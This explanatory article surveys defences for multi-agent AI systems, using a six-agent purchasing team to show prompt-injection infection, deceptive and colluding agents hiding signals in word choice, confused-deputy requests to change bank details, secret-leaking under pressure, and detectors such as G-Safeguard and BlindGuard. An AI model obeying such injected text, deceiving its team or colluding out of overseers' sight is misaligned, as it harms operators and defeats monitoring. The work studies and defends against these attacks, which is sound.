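# Layered defences for multi-agent AI systems: topology control, credibility scoring, paraphrasing and visibility limits

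## How groups of AI agents are compromised, and what a layer of defence does

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more separately addressed AI agents whose outputs affect one another through messages, shared memory, votes or delegated tasks. Each agent is usually a large language model running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and observes the outcome. Connecting several agents lets an operator split a large job among specialists, but it also lets one agent mislead another. A defence that inspects agents one at a time may miss misleading content passed between them. Researchers have developed partial defences, including controls on which agents can communicate, scores for each agent's reliability, the rewriting of messages, and limits on what each agent may read.

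The definition follows the one in *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a "systematization of knowledge" (the security field's name for a structured survey) covering 197 works. It counts the agents that can be addressed, regardless of how many models they run on. Six agents running on the same model count as six, while an agent that samples ten answers and keeps the best counts as one.

Organisations in mid-2026 rarely designed agents to coordinate, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government that drew on consultations with industry. Coding products are the exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Elsewhere, agents mostly interact by accident, when they edit the same document, calendar or codebase.

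### A team of six

Suppose a manufacturer sets up six agents to choose among three suppliers of a part and place the order. A retriever reads the suppliers' websites and the firm's own files. Two analysts judge the offers. A coder writes and runs scripts, and is the only agent with credentials for the purchasing database. A reviewer checks the drafts and scripts. A coordinator assigns the work, combines the results and releases the answer.

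The retriever sends the analysts a summary as a message. It also writes notes in a notebook that all six agents can read. This notebook is shared memory. Unlike a message, a note stays after its author has gone, so an agent that starts work next week may still act on it. The agents vote when the analysts and the reviewer each name a supplier and the coordinator takes the majority choice. The coordinator delegates when it tells the coder to place the order, and the coder then uses its power to change the database for a request that began elsewhere in the team.

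### Five ways the team can fail

One supplier's web page might contain text telling AI agents to favour that supplier and to pass the instruction on. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model obeys text it was given as data. If the retriever copies the text into its summary, the analysts read it next, and then the reviewer. This is an example of infection, the spread of a harmful instruction or false claim from one agent to others through their normal communication. Yang and colleagues class infection as a containment failure because the influence spreads beyond the agent where it entered and remains effective elsewhere.

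*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early measurement of how fast a malicious instruction can spread between agents. It simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents running on GPT-4o, with one agent compromised at the start. Each turn, the agents talked in random pairs. They shared no memory, so the instruction could spread only through these conversations. It reached every agent after 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and 6.3 turns in the town of 20. The paper gives percentages for the larger towns. If these are turns per agent, the instruction took about 7 turns to reach all 30 agents and 10.7 to reach all 50, so the town of 50 took little more than twice as long as the town of 10.

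The growth was roughly logistic. If I of N agents are infected, an infected agent meets a healthy one with a probability of about (N − I)/N, so the number of new infections per turn is roughly proportional to I(N − I)/N. While I is small, this is close to I and the growth looks exponential. Growth slows as fewer healthy agents remain, and stops when all N are infected. If every agent has one partner per turn, the infected group can at most double each turn, so ten agents need at least four turns. The measured 4.7 turns is a little above that minimum.

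The spread depended on the agents' memory, though, which ranked past events by importance and recalled only the top few. The attack inflated its own ranking, and when the researchers removed that feature, the infection died out after three turns. Lee and Tiwari also tested chains of agents with fixed jobs. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that reach a stated goal, was about 20% lower in these chains when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation. The models are two years old, so the speeds measured may not predict how fast an infection would spread among newer ones.

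*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies self-spreading attacks on long-running agents that keep files, and proposes a defence. Hostile text is already in circulation. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, although the count does not show how many agents obeyed.

The team can reach a wrong answer without anything spreading between agents. One analyst may be a compromised agent, which works against the system's purpose because someone attacked it, manipulated it or built it to do so. That analyst can argue for the worse supplier. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents had to recover the facts of a story by pooling evidence in discussion. Each of three models worked through 120 stories in honest groups and did another 120 runs with one deceiver. The share of runs that ended in a truthful majority, not counting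 the deceiver's vote, fell from 72.50% to 14.17%. It fell partly because some members believed the lie and partly because others became unsure.

Despite that large drop, discussion does not always let the worst agent decide the group's answer. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared debate with a plain majority vote when some agents held false information in good faith. With one such agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on an ethics task it was worse for all three models, by 0.07 to 0.12. When most agents were misinformed, debate beat the vote for two of the models, by up to 0.24. Peers that disagreed with a lone misinformed agent adopted its answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenter's. The agent influenced the group because it dissented more often and because of where it came in the speaking order.

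So whether the two analysts should talk before they vote seems to depend on how the evidence is divided between them. If each has enough to judge the offers alone, voting without discussion limits a bad analyst to one vote. But if one has the price lists and the other has the delivery records, they need to share what they know, or both will be guessing. In either case the aim is to protect the group's decision, so Yang and colleagues treat a failure here as one of collective-decision integrity.

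A second compromised agent does more harm than the number of compromised agents suggests, because the two can collude. Collusion is coordination between agents that the operator did not intend, whether open or through hidden signals. Classical results on fault-tolerant agreement require fewer than a third of the members to be faulty, so a group of six can tolerate only one. If an analyst and the reviewer collude, the coordinator sees an assessment and a separate approval, and takes their agreement as evidence. Their messages may look innocent, since language models can hide information in their choice of words, as Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. A way of passing information inside ordinary-looking messages is called a covert channel.

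Yang and colleagues call the resulting harm loss of independence. It can arise without collusion, because two analysts on the same base model share its blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The coordinator cannot distinguish collusion from a shared mistake by looking only at the votes. Unplanned coordination has also happened outside simplified laboratory settings. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents organised themselves before a breach in July 2026. *約1,200のAIエージェントはなぜ「集団暴走」したのか OpenAIの事故で何が起きた？* (TECH+, 2026) puts their number at about 1,200, all supposedly isolated from one another.

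Private data can leak from a team even when no agent is malicious. Suppose the firm keeps the unit price it now pays for a part confidential. The retriever gives one analyst last year's total spending on the part and gives the other the number of parts bought. A report that contains both figures reveals the price, although neither figure does so alone. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that summaries and plans can carry sensitive information past access controls in this way, even when no agent has passed on the raw data. Written instructions to protect private information are a weak defence. Reid and colleagues cite leakage rates of roughly 40% when agents summarised meetings among several parties, despite explicit privacy instructions in the prompt.

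Pressure from other agents can make an agent more likely to leak secrets. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* covers a test by the research company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair a broken pricing service while guarding a secret token. A forum of 24 other agents offered the solution but demanded the token first. The coding agents gave it up in 15% of 181 trials, compared with 2% on ordinary forums. One of the models refused in all 50 trials, so the average across models should not be taken as the rate for any particular one. Yang and colleagues call this type of failure a cross-principal confidentiality breach, where a "principal" is a separately addressed participant.

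In the last of the five failures, an agent uses authority on behalf of someone who never had it. For example, the hidden text on the supplier's web page could instead be an instruction to change the supplier's bank details in the purchasing database.

1. The retriever, which may read any public page, includes the request in its summary as something the supplier needs.
2. The coordinator turns the summary into a plan, and one item of the plan is to update the bank details.
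3. The coder receives the item from the coordinator, whose requests it normally carries out, and runs the script.

Each step looks proper to the agent that takes it. The violation is visible only to someone who traces the request back to its origin and asks whether a web page should be able to change a payment record. Yang and colleagues analyse a published attack of the same kind, in which outside content passes through trusted agents to a coding or email agent with privileged tools. They call the result a transitive authorization failure, and an older name for it in computer security is the confused deputy. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially prone to it because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

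Yang and colleagues list seven families of risk, including two that the five failures leave out. In one, a system's goals are redirected over a long run. In the other, one participant exhausts or blocks resources that others need, and service is lost. There is less direct evidence on these two than on the five failures.

### Where the attacker stands

An attacker of the purchasing team could occupy any of four positions. An outsider, like the supplier with the doctored page, has the least formal power and controls only content that the team will read. A user can abuse the right to give the team tasks. Someone who controls a member agent can speak in its name, cast its votes and use its tools. Finally, an attacker could control part of the shared infrastructure: the coordinator, the notebook, the software that routes messages, or the defence itself.

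These positions do not rank attackers by the harm they can do, since an outsider whose text reaches the coder may achieve more than an insider who controls one analyst. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore also consider the attacker's place in the graph of agents and how far influence can travel from there. A compromised retriever feeds both analysts, while a compromised coder may receive a lot but send little. They also assume, as is usual in conventional security, that all compromised members work for one adversary and share what they know.

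The fourth position is directly relevant to defences because a model that rewrites every message, or a program that keeps every agent's score, is itself a shared component. An attacker who takes control of it can affect every agent whose messages or scores it handles.

### What interaction adds

Some failures in multi-agent systems could also occur with a single agent. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a failure, and the purchasing team illustrates each. If the retriever repeats a false delivery date from a web page, the error is inherited, because the retriever would have made it working alone. If the same page can reach the purchasing database only because other agents pass its request along, interaction has amplified the failure. If two harmless figures together reveal the unit price, the failure is created by composition, since neither figure contains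 the price. Collusion between the analyst and the reviewer is structurally multi-agent, because it requires at least two agents.

To test inherited, amplified and composed failures, an experimenter can remove the relation between the agents, run the task again, and see whether the failure persists, shrinks or vanishes. This does not work for collusion, because removing the relation also removes the property under study. The experimenter instead has to keep the agents connected and vary how they connect.

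The distinction matters when choosing a defence. Cutting links between agents will not stop the retriever from trusting bad input, and a more careful retriever will not stop two accurate figures from revealing a secret when combined. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in these systems non-compositional, meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. A group can also be safer than a lone agent, since a reviewer may catch an error that the lone agent would have let through. Yang and colleagues caution that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the models, the roles and the property at stake.

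### What a layer does

A layer is a control that interrupts one step of a failure. Reid and colleagues describe prevention similarly, as removing a condition that makes a failure likely or breaking the mechanism by which that condition leads to it. They treat recovery separately, as detecting a failure already under way and limiting its consequences.

A layer can be judged by the five-part contract that Yang and colleagues apply to every defence in their survey. The contract specifies which path the defence is supposed to cut, what it can observe, what it can change and when, which components must stay trustworthy, and what can still be repaired if the defence fails. Applying it can reveal a defence's limits. For instance, a filter on the retriever's messages cannot observe the shared notebook, and a control that blocks one step does not close every other route to the same harm.

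Four kinds of layer are at issue here:

- Topology control sets which agents can send messages directly to which others, either before a run or by removing links while the agents work.
- Credibility scoring gives each agent a number, learned from its past contributions, that determines how much its output counts.
- Paraphrasing puts a trusted model between sender and receiver to rewrite each message, keeping the meaning and changing the wording.
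- Visibility limits restrict which messages, memory, identities or data an agent may read.

These defences act at different points on the path from web page to bank details. The operator could remove any direct link between the retriever and the coordinator, so that messages pass through the analysts first. The coordinator could give less weight to a retriever with a poor record. A paraphraser might break up the hidden instruction, unless it preserves the request along with the rest of the meaning. A visibility limit could keep raw web text away from every agent that holds credentials. None of the four checks whether the coder has permission to change a payment record on this request. That check requires access control, with fresh authorisation for each privileged action, and a team whose coder can write to the purchasing database needs it whichever layers it adds.

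## Choosing who talks to whom before the system runs

Operators usually set a team's topology, the graph of its direct message links, in software before the first task arrives. This requires no extra model calls and no judgement about which agent to suspect, so it probably adds the least overhead of the four layers. But operators have to choose the topology without knowing where an attacker will get in.

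### The common shapes

Yang and colleagues list the shapes that recur in research. With ten agents they look like this:

- A chain links each agent to the next. It has nine links, and a message needs nine steps to travel from one end to the other.
- A ring joins the two ends of the chain, so no agent is more than five steps from any other.
- A star connects nine outer agents to one hub. Any two outer agents are two steps apart, and everything they tell each other passes through the hub.
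- A tree branches out from a root. Many hierarchical systems are trees in which agents higher up delegate work and collect the results, although researchers use "hierarchical" for several different designs.
- A complete graph links every pair of agents. That takes 45 links, and every agent is one step from every other.

Long paths help only if the agents along them sometimes stop bad content. If each agent passes it on with probability p, it survives k steps with probability p^k. Over four steps, the probability of survival is 6% when p is 0.5, but 72% when p is 0.92. Extra links shorten the paths and add routes, so one careful agent can no longer block the spread alone. A central agent such as the hub shortens everyone's paths, so an attacker who controls it is one step away from the whole team.

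### The epidemic threshold

A rule from network science reduces much of this to one number, which is a property of the network. The rule comes from *Epidemic Spreading in Real Networks* (Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2003), which *Virus Spread in Networks* (Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij, 2009) credits with first linking that property to the spread of an epidemic. The underlying model treats each node as either healthy or infected. An infected node passes the infection along each of its links at rate β and recovers at rate δ, after which it can be infected again.

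Write x_i for the probability that agent i is infected, and let A_ij equal 1 if agents i and j share a link and 0 if they do not. While infection is still rare,

rate of change of x_i ≈ β · Σ_j A_ij x_j − δ · x_i

The sum is the infection arriving from neighbours, and the last term is recovery. Some patterns of infection across the graph grow faster than others. The fastest grows at the rate βλ₁ − δ, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix A, roughly the factor by which one round of passing things along the links multiplies that pattern. Growth is positive, and the infection persists, when

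β/δ > 1/λ₁

With ten agents, every agent in the complete graph has nine neighbours, so the eigenvalue λ₁ is 9 and the threshold is 0.11. Every agent in the ring has two neighbours, so λ₁ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. In the star, the hub reaches nine agents but each of them reaches only the hub. The infection therefore multiplies by nine over two steps, which is equivalent to a factor of √9 per step, so λ₁ is 3 and the threshold is 0.33.

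If the ratio of transmission to recovery is 0.25, the infection persists in the complete graph and settles at about 56% of the agents (1 − 1/(0.25 × 9)). It dies out in the star and the ring.

### What recovery means for an AI agent

An agent recovers when it stops acting on a false claim or a planted instruction. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the same criterion to language-model agents and count forgetting, self-correction and external verification as recovery. The infection in Lee and Tiwari's simulated towns died out through forgetting.

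Agents rarely seem to recover without help. Xie and colleagues planted one false claim in teams with four different topologies and estimated β and δ, as probabilities per round, from how it spread. β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and δ from 0 to 0.025, so β was at least about 15 times δ in every topology. Between 82% and 100% of the agents ended up with the claim.

Any graph with at least one two-way link has a largest eigenvalue of 1 or more, so its threshold cannot exceed 1. At a ratio of 15, rearranging two-way links could therefore only have slowed the claim, not stopped it. At the lowest fitted β, the ten-agent ring would fall below its threshold only if δ exceeded 0.74, meaning that about three in four misled agents recovered each round. The complete graph would need a δ above 3.3, which is impossible for a probability. An operator who wants the threshold to protect a sparse team also needs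 to raise the recovery rate, for instance by making agents check claims against a trusted source.

### Where the model misleads

The formula is an approximation even for computer viruses, because it replaces each node's random state with an average. Van Mieghem and colleagues point out that in the exact model of a finite network, the infection always dies out eventually, because the all-healthy state is the only one the network can never leave. Above the threshold, though, this can take too long for anyone to observe.

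*Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) gives 1/λ₁ as a lower bound on the exact threshold, very close for the complete graph and less accurate for the star. The star's true threshold can therefore only be higher than 0.33, so the conclusion that it does not sustain spread at 0.25 still holds.

Chance also affects whether an infection spreads in a group this small. *Die-out Probability in SIS Epidemic Processes on Networks* (2016) estimates the probability of early extinction from the largest eigenvalue, the infection rate and the number of nodes infected at the start. In the complete graph at β/δ = 0.25, an infected agent transmits at a total rate of 9β, or 2.25δ. A simple branching calculation puts the chance of early extinction at about 44% (1/2.25) if one agent is infected at the start and about 20% if two are.

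In a pipeline where messages flow only forward, a false claim that enters at the front can mislead every agent down the line, and the final answer may be wrong long before any agent recovers. The threshold rule doesn't capture this risk. The pipeline has no loops, so its largest eigenvalue is 0 and its threshold is infinite, which, taken literally, would make it safe at any transmission rate.

For security, the most damaging assumption is that every agent recovers, because an attacker who controls an agent can keep it hostile. *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) extends the rule to nodes that recover at different rates. The infection dies out if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix βA − D has a real part no greater than zero, where D holds each node's recovery rate on its diagonal. If the hub of a star never recovers, that condition fails for every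 positive β, so there is no threshold. When the ratio of infection rate to recovery rate is 0.25, each outer agent spends a fifth of its time infected (0.25/1.25) while the hub stays hostile.

The model also gives healthy neighbours no influence, although in a real team an honest agent may persuade a misled one to change its mind. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by using a different model, taken from research on how people form opinions. Each agent's new belief is a weighted mix of its starting belief, its current belief and the average belief of its neighbours. The weight on the starting belief is the agent's stubbornness. Abedini and colleagues report that the model closely matches the behaviour of language-model agents in stars and complete graphs, and that a single agent can take over the group if it is stubborn and persuasive enough.

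The table below compares the two models on the same ten agents, one of which stays compromised. In the epidemic column, the ratio is 0.25. In the opinion column, each honest agent gives half its weight to its original, correct belief and half to the average of its neighbours' beliefs, while the compromised agent never changes its belief.

| Topology and attacker | Epidemic threshold if all agents could recover | Honest agents infected (epidemic model) | Average belief in the lie (opinion model) |
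|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 0.11 | 59% | 10% |
| Star, hub compromised | 0.33 | 20% | 50% |
| Star, outer agent compromised | 0.33 | 9% | 4% |
| Ring | 0.50 | 6% | 8% |

The epidemic and opinion models give different results for the complete graph. In the epidemic model, links can only spread infection, so the complete graph is the most vulnerable because it has the most links. In the opinion model, links also carry honest agents' opinions, and the attacker is only one of each honest agent's nine neighbours. A compromised hub has more influence over its outer agents because it is their only neighbour.

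An infection model probably fits a planted instruction that needs only one reading to work, because honest messages don't cancel it. If agents weigh a false claim against other claims, an opinion model probably fits better. An operator choosing between a star and a complete graph is therefore partly deciding which of these attacks to guard against more.

### NetSafe: the same attack on five topologies

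Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false claims directly in *NetSafe*, using teams of six GPT-4o-mini agents. One agent in each team was an attacker instructed to defend a wrong answer. Each agent first answered a question alone, then in later rounds read its neighbours' answers and reasoning and could revise its own. The score was the accuracy of the five honest agents, averaged over three runs.

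On 153 true-or-false facts, honest agents in every topology started at about 94% accuracy. After the last round, accuracy was 84.18% in the chain, 80.39% in the complete graph, 78.17% in the ring, 75.03% in the binary tree and 66.80% in the star. The star had started at 95.03%, so it lost 29.7% of its initial accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude that more connected networks are more vulnerable, and recommend sparse ones.

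The results support that claim less clearly than the headline figure suggests. The complete graph is the most connected of the five topologies, yet it came second on the facts and first on a set of 113 maths problems, where less than three points separated the best from the worst. This is closer to what the opinion model predicts.

The attacker's position also differed between topologies. The graph measures that Yu and colleagues publish fit an attacker at the end of the chain, at the root of the tree and at the hub of the star. The values for the "star" match a hub whose five outer agents also form a ring. In that graph, each honest agent heard from three agents, including the attacker. In the complete graph, each heard from five, including the attacker, and in the chain, four of the five honest agents never heard from the attacker directly. The experiment therefore compares attacker positions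 as much as it compares topologies. A chain with the attacker in the middle might have scored differently.

The complete graph's advantage depends on honest agents being in the majority. On the maths problems, its accuracy was 89.38% with no attackers and 44.25% with five. The chain was the most accurate topology in five of six settings as the number of attackers varied.

Yu and colleagues also found that larger teams were not safer. In the star, going from seven honest agents to nine, still with one attacker, lowered accuracy on the facts from 74.88% to 71.1%. The tree's accuracy rose from 78.17% to 83.94% as it grew, then slipped to 82.57%. Abedini and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from their model, in which additional honest agents protect the group. In the NetSafe star, each new outer agent would still hear the hub as one of three voices, which could explain why adding agents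 did not help much, but not why accuracy fell.

Topology made little difference when the agents' training already led them to reject the content. When honest agents were asked to identify statements that expressed stereotypes, their accuracy stayed at or above 99.6% in all five topologies, although an attacker argued the other way. In the complete graph, the attacker's accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% as the honest agents' arguments reached it. With harmful content, a single honest agent among five attackers produced text with a toxicity score of 0.097, while the attackers averaged 0.920.

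### Two studies that rank the structures differently

NetSafe measures what the honest agents believe. An operator usually cares more about whether the team completes its task, and two studies of that question appear to contradict each other.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty in six existing systems, of which two were hierarchical, two flat and two linear. They either rewrote the agent's profile so that it made stealthy mistakes or altered its messages, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and worked on coding, maths, translation and evaluating text. Performance fell by 5.5 points in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones.

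Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, kept the agents honest but damaged the messages between them. Some messages never arrived, and others were late, incomplete, corrupted or outdated. Across 100 tasks in web browsing, software engineering and office work, and with three newer models, the flat structure still completed 53.0% of its tasks. The sequential structure completed only 3.3%, and the hierarchical structure, which had done best in the earlier study, completed 3.2%.

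Huang and colleagues classify two different designs as hierarchical. One has two debaters who answer the same question and a judge who compares their answers. The other has four agents that work through several rounds, with a critic giving the final result. They attribute the resilience of these systems to the higher-level agent, which always sees several versions of the answer. If one debater is wrong, the other's answer gives the judge a reason to doubt it. In a linear system, the tester receives one program from one coder and has nothing to compare it with.

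Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical system has one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor receives no rival answer and the worker's evidence can reach it by only one route. Their sequential system runs from a planner to a worker, then to a verifier and a final decision-maker. The flat system is the same chain plus a direct link from the worker to the decision-maker, so the evidence still arrives if the message to the verifier is lost.

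That link helps only with faults that occur after the routes split. When the worker's evidence failed to reach the verifier, the flat system succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential one. The gap was below 0.7 points when the fault struck earlier, at the request to the worker or the tool's result. Five of the six faults in the main experiment struck after the split, so the 53.0% reflects the choice of faults as well as the topology. If more faults had struck before the split, the three structures would have had much more similar results.

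A system needs several versions of an answer to correct a wrong one, and a second route to get a message through if the first copy is damaged. The second route doesn't help if the worker sending the message is compromised, because both routes then carry the same false message. Two debaters can give a judge different answers to compare, but that doesn't help if the judge's decision never arrives.

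The second route also did little about damage that the agents failed to notice. In the sequential system, 17.6% of all runs failed without any immediate warning, compared with 16.6% in the flat one. Most of these failures in the flat system came from messages that were still readable but had missing or altered content.

The size of the gaps in Huang and colleagues' results deserves some caution because they tested only two systems per structure, and the systems differ in their prompts, roles and number of agents. The linear and flat groups also each include a system that only writes code, the task that errors hurt most (an average fall of 22.6 points), while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. Some of the linear group's 23.7-point drop may therefore come from coding rather than from the structure. Huang and colleagues' explanation of why a judge helps is more persuasive than their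 exact ranking of the structures.

### Searching for a robust topology in advance

Before the system goes live, an operator can use a program to search for a better graph than the textbook shapes, or to remove links from an existing graph until it is harder to attack.

A search over communication graphs needs a way to score candidates that takes little compute. Six agents have 15 possible two-way links, which give 32,768 possible graphs, and ten agents have about 35 trillion possible graphs. Even for six agents, running real tests on every graph with an attacker in every position would take far too much compute. A practical method scores graphs by formula, keeps a few and tests those with real agents and deliberate faults.

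Yu and colleagues tested whether graph measures can predict the results of real runs, and found the outcome discouraging. They ranked their five topologies by several measures and compared each ranking with final accuracy, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Network efficiency, which is based on average path lengths, was nearly useless as a predictor, with a correlation of 0.067 across the three tasks. The attacker's eigenvector centrality, which is high when the attacker's neighbours are themselves well connected, averaged −0.567. Yu and colleagues count this as a failure because the correlation is negative.

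On both the factual and the common-sense questions the correlation was −0.90, which is almost a perfect ordering. The negative sign is expected, because a more central attacker should leave the honest agents less accurate. On maths the correlation was 0.10, so the measure did not predict accuracy there. Five topologies are too few to settle the matter, but centrality looks like a reasonable first filter when the danger is false claims. The operator can act on it by keeping the agents most exposed to outside content, such as the purchasing team's retriever, out of central positions.

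The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, can guide which links to remove. Cutting the link between agents i and j lowers λ₁ by roughly 2·v_i·v_j, where v_i and v_j are the agents' centralities, scaled so that the squares of all agents' centralities sum to 1. A program can therefore cut links between central agents first, skipping any link the job requires, then recalculate and repeat.

If all six agents in the purchasing team can message one another, the eigenvalue λ₁ is 5 and the threshold is 0.2. Suppose the operator keeps only six links: the retriever to both analysts, both analysts to the reviewer, the reviewer to the coordinator, and the coordinator to the coder. λ₁ falls to about 2.17 and the threshold rises to 0.46. A request hidden in a web page now has to pass from the retriever through three other agents to reach the coder.

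But this graph breaks the vote, because the analysts can no longer tell the coordinator which supplier they prefer. The coordinator learns their choices from the reviewer, and a compromised reviewer can report three votes for the worse supplier. Restoring the two links from the analysts to the coordinator fixes this but lowers the threshold to 0.34. An optimiser based only on the eigenvalue would have removed those links. It also has to be told which decisions depend on independent reports, and must treat the links that carry those reports as fixed.

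Removing enough links turns the team into a chain with a λ₁ of 1.80 and a threshold of 0.55. The chain was the safest topology in NetSafe on both the factual and the common-sense questions, but linear systems came last in Huang and colleagues' study and close to last in Zhou and colleagues'. Differences in scoring partly explain this. NetSafe averaged the accuracy of all the honest agents, so a chain does well if the agents far from the attacker remain correct. The other two studies scored the finished task, which in a pipeline depends on every agent. A chain is a sensible choice for slowing contagion among agents that each do their own work. But if each agent's output is the next one's only input, an attacker in the middle controls everything that follows.

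An operator can also add to a sparse graph where it is weakest. Huang and colleagues added an inspector, an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages, and let each existing agent challenge the messages it received. Together, the two measures recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to the faulty agent. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, switching from either of the other structures to the flat one rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

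Each added link also gives an attacker another route. If messages can travel both ways, the direct link that turns Zhou and colleagues' chain into the flat structure lowers the epidemic threshold from 0.62 to 0.46. A new source of evidence is more useful than another copy of the old one. Zhou and colleagues found that forwarding corrupted evidence a second time preserved the error, whereas fetching the information again could correct it. In the purchasing team, the reviewer might look up delivery dates independently of the retriever. That would also expose the reviewer to hostile web pages, so it should hold no credentials.

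A graph fixed in advance cannot respond when an agent turns hostile, which pruning links during a run is meant to do. It also protects only the channels that the operator remembered to include. All six purchasing agents can read and write the shared notebook, so a note from the retriever is one step from the coder regardless of the message links. The effective topology is therefore a complete graph with a threshold of 0.2. The eigenvalue calculation is useful only if it counts every shared file, calendar and database as a set of links, or if the operator separately restricts who can read them.

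## Finding suspect agents and cutting their links during a run

Pruning removes communication links during a run, usually those of a suspect agent. The routing software can easily delete a link, but deciding which agent to cut off is much harder, and researchers have tried several methods.

### G-Safeguard

Researchers often measure new detectors against the one that Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented in *G-Safeguard* (2025). It runs at the end of each round of conversation:

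1. A small language model turns everything an agent has written so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. The program builds a graph of who said what to whom. Each agent is a node with its own embedding, and each link carries an embedding of the messages sent along it.
3. A graph neural network, a model that computes over nodes and links, updates each agent's numbers using the numbers of the agents that write to it and the messages they sent. After several passes, the numbers describe the agent's surroundings as well as its own words.
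4. The network converts each description into a probability that the agent is under attack.
5. The program deletes the outgoing links of the agents it flags, and the next round begins.

The check has to run every round because an agent that was honest in round one may be repeating the lie by round two. A flagged agent still receives messages and keeps its tools, so cutting the coder's outgoing links in the purchasing team would not stop it from writing to the database.

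Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents, with the attackers labelled. An operator who wants to use the method therefore needs a complete log of the team's messages and examples of attacks similar to those the team will face.

Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on five models from 2024, in chains, trees, stars and random graphs. In the prompt-injection tests, attackers spread wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from CSQA, which covers common sense, and MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects. Other tests used tool attacks and poisoned memory. The attack success rate is the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. After three rounds, G-Safeguard had lowered this rate by an average of 21.4 percentage points on CSQA, 22.0 on MMLU, 12.7 for tool attacks and 16.3 for poisoned memory.

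In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents on CSQA, the rate after three rounds was 45.9% without the defence and 27.5% with it. The rate was already 29.1% before the agents read each other's answers, presumably in part because it also counts honest mistakes. So the defence prevented nearly all of the spread in that chain.

Across the four topologies, the defence cut the success rate of tool attacks by an average of 34 points for GPT-4o-mini, whose conversations had trained the detector, but by only about 7 points for the other four models. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded 3 to 8 points more often with the defence than without it in every topology. The detector transferred much better to other models on false claims, where the reduction for DeepSeek-V3 on CSQA averaged 37 points.

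The average drop for poisoned memory should be 15.0 points, not 16.3, because one entry is wrong. For GPT-4o-mini in a chain, the rate fell from 18.13% to 9.95%, a drop of 8.18 points, but the results list it as 33.58, the drop in the neighbouring column.

Wang and colleagues found that a detector trained on teams of eight agents also worked on teams of 20 to 80. With 65 agents, the attack success rate after three rounds fell from 50.8% to 11.5%, and with 80 it fell from 22.8% to 2.2%.

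### Detection without labelled attacks

Few operators have a collection of labelled attacks on their own team. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train a detector on ordinary conversations only. They describe each agent by three embeddings: that of its own response, the average of its neighbours' and the average of the whole team's. To give the detector something to find, they pick some agents and add random noise to their embeddings, in proportion to each embedding's length. The network learns to place normal agents close together and the corrupted ones far from them. During a run, each agent's anomaly score is

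score of agent i = −(average similarity between agent i and all the agents)

so the agent least like the rest gets the highest score. Miao and colleagues then cut the links of the suspects in both directions, according to their description, although the formula they print removes links at one end only. A two-way cut stops a hostile agent from collecting more information. It also stops an honest agent, flagged by mistake, from receiving anything that might correct it.

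BlindGuard, which is trained without labels, is somewhat less accurate than G-Safeguard against familiar attacks. In a GPT-4o-mini chain on CSQA, the attack success rate after three rounds was 42.3% with no defence, 23.7% with BlindGuard and 19.3% with G-Safeguard. BlindGuard did better when Miao and colleagues trained both detectors to detect prompt injection and then attacked the agents' memory. They measured how often each detector scored a randomly chosen compromised agent higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where guessing gives 50%. G-Safeguard did so 60% to 64% of the time, down from about 95% in the main tests, while BlindGuard did so 73% to 79% of the time.

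BlindGuard depends on honest agents resembling one another and on clean training conversations. Resemblance is a fair assumption when all the agents are answering the same question. But in the purchasing team, the coder writes scripts while the analysts write about suppliers, so an honest coder might look like an outlier unless the network has learned in training to ignore the difference.

### Scoring influence in a network that changes

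Both detectors look at what agents write. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, look at whether other agents take it up. A language model outside the team reads each message together with the recipient's next output and gives the pair a score g: 1 if the recipient adopted the content, 0 if it made little difference, and −1 if the recipient contradicted it. In the last round, each agent scores 1 if its answer matches the team's and −1 if it does not. The program then works backwards:

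score of agent i in a round = average over its recipients j of (g_ij × score of j in the next round)

Each agent's total is its average over the rounds. If an agent's total differs from the other agents' totals by at least 1.5 on average, the program flags that agent and cuts off its messages.

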